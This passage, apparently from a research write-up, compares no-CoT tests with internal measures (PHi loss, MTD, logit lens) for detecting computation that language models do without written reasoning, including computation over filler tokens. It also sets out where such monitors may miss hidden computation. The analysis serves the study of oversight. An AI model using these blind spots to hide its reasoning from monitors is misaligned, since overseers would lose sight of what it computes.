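A no-CoT test checks whether the computation led to the right answer, which PHi loss, MTD and settling depth do not. If a model solves new equations without written reasoning, it must have done enough computation to solve them, whatever its internal scores are. Ward and colleagues treat their horizon as a lower bound, since reasoning models may do badly just because they are rarely asked for a short answer. The horizon is given in minutes of a person's work, so it doesn't show how many steps the model took or in which layers.

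Measuring PHi loss or MTD on the same questions could help, but nobody seems to have published such measurements. Herrmann and colleagues tested both measures on maths problems, but they used written solutions. The logit lens results of Brauer and colleagues are the closest substitute, because they show which intermediate values a model holds while it answers without written reasoning.

DeepSeek trained V3 with a multi-token prediction head, so measuring MTD on the equations would take little extra work. But MTD would probably miss computation done over filler tokens, for the same reason it would miss a running parity. At each dot, both predictors would expect another dot, and when the answer is due, the shallow one might find the finished result in the earlier hidden states. PHi loss is more likely to detect this computation. If the intermediate values form below the PHi layer and the top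 layers need them, the codes at the dots have to contain them, even though the next token is just another dot.
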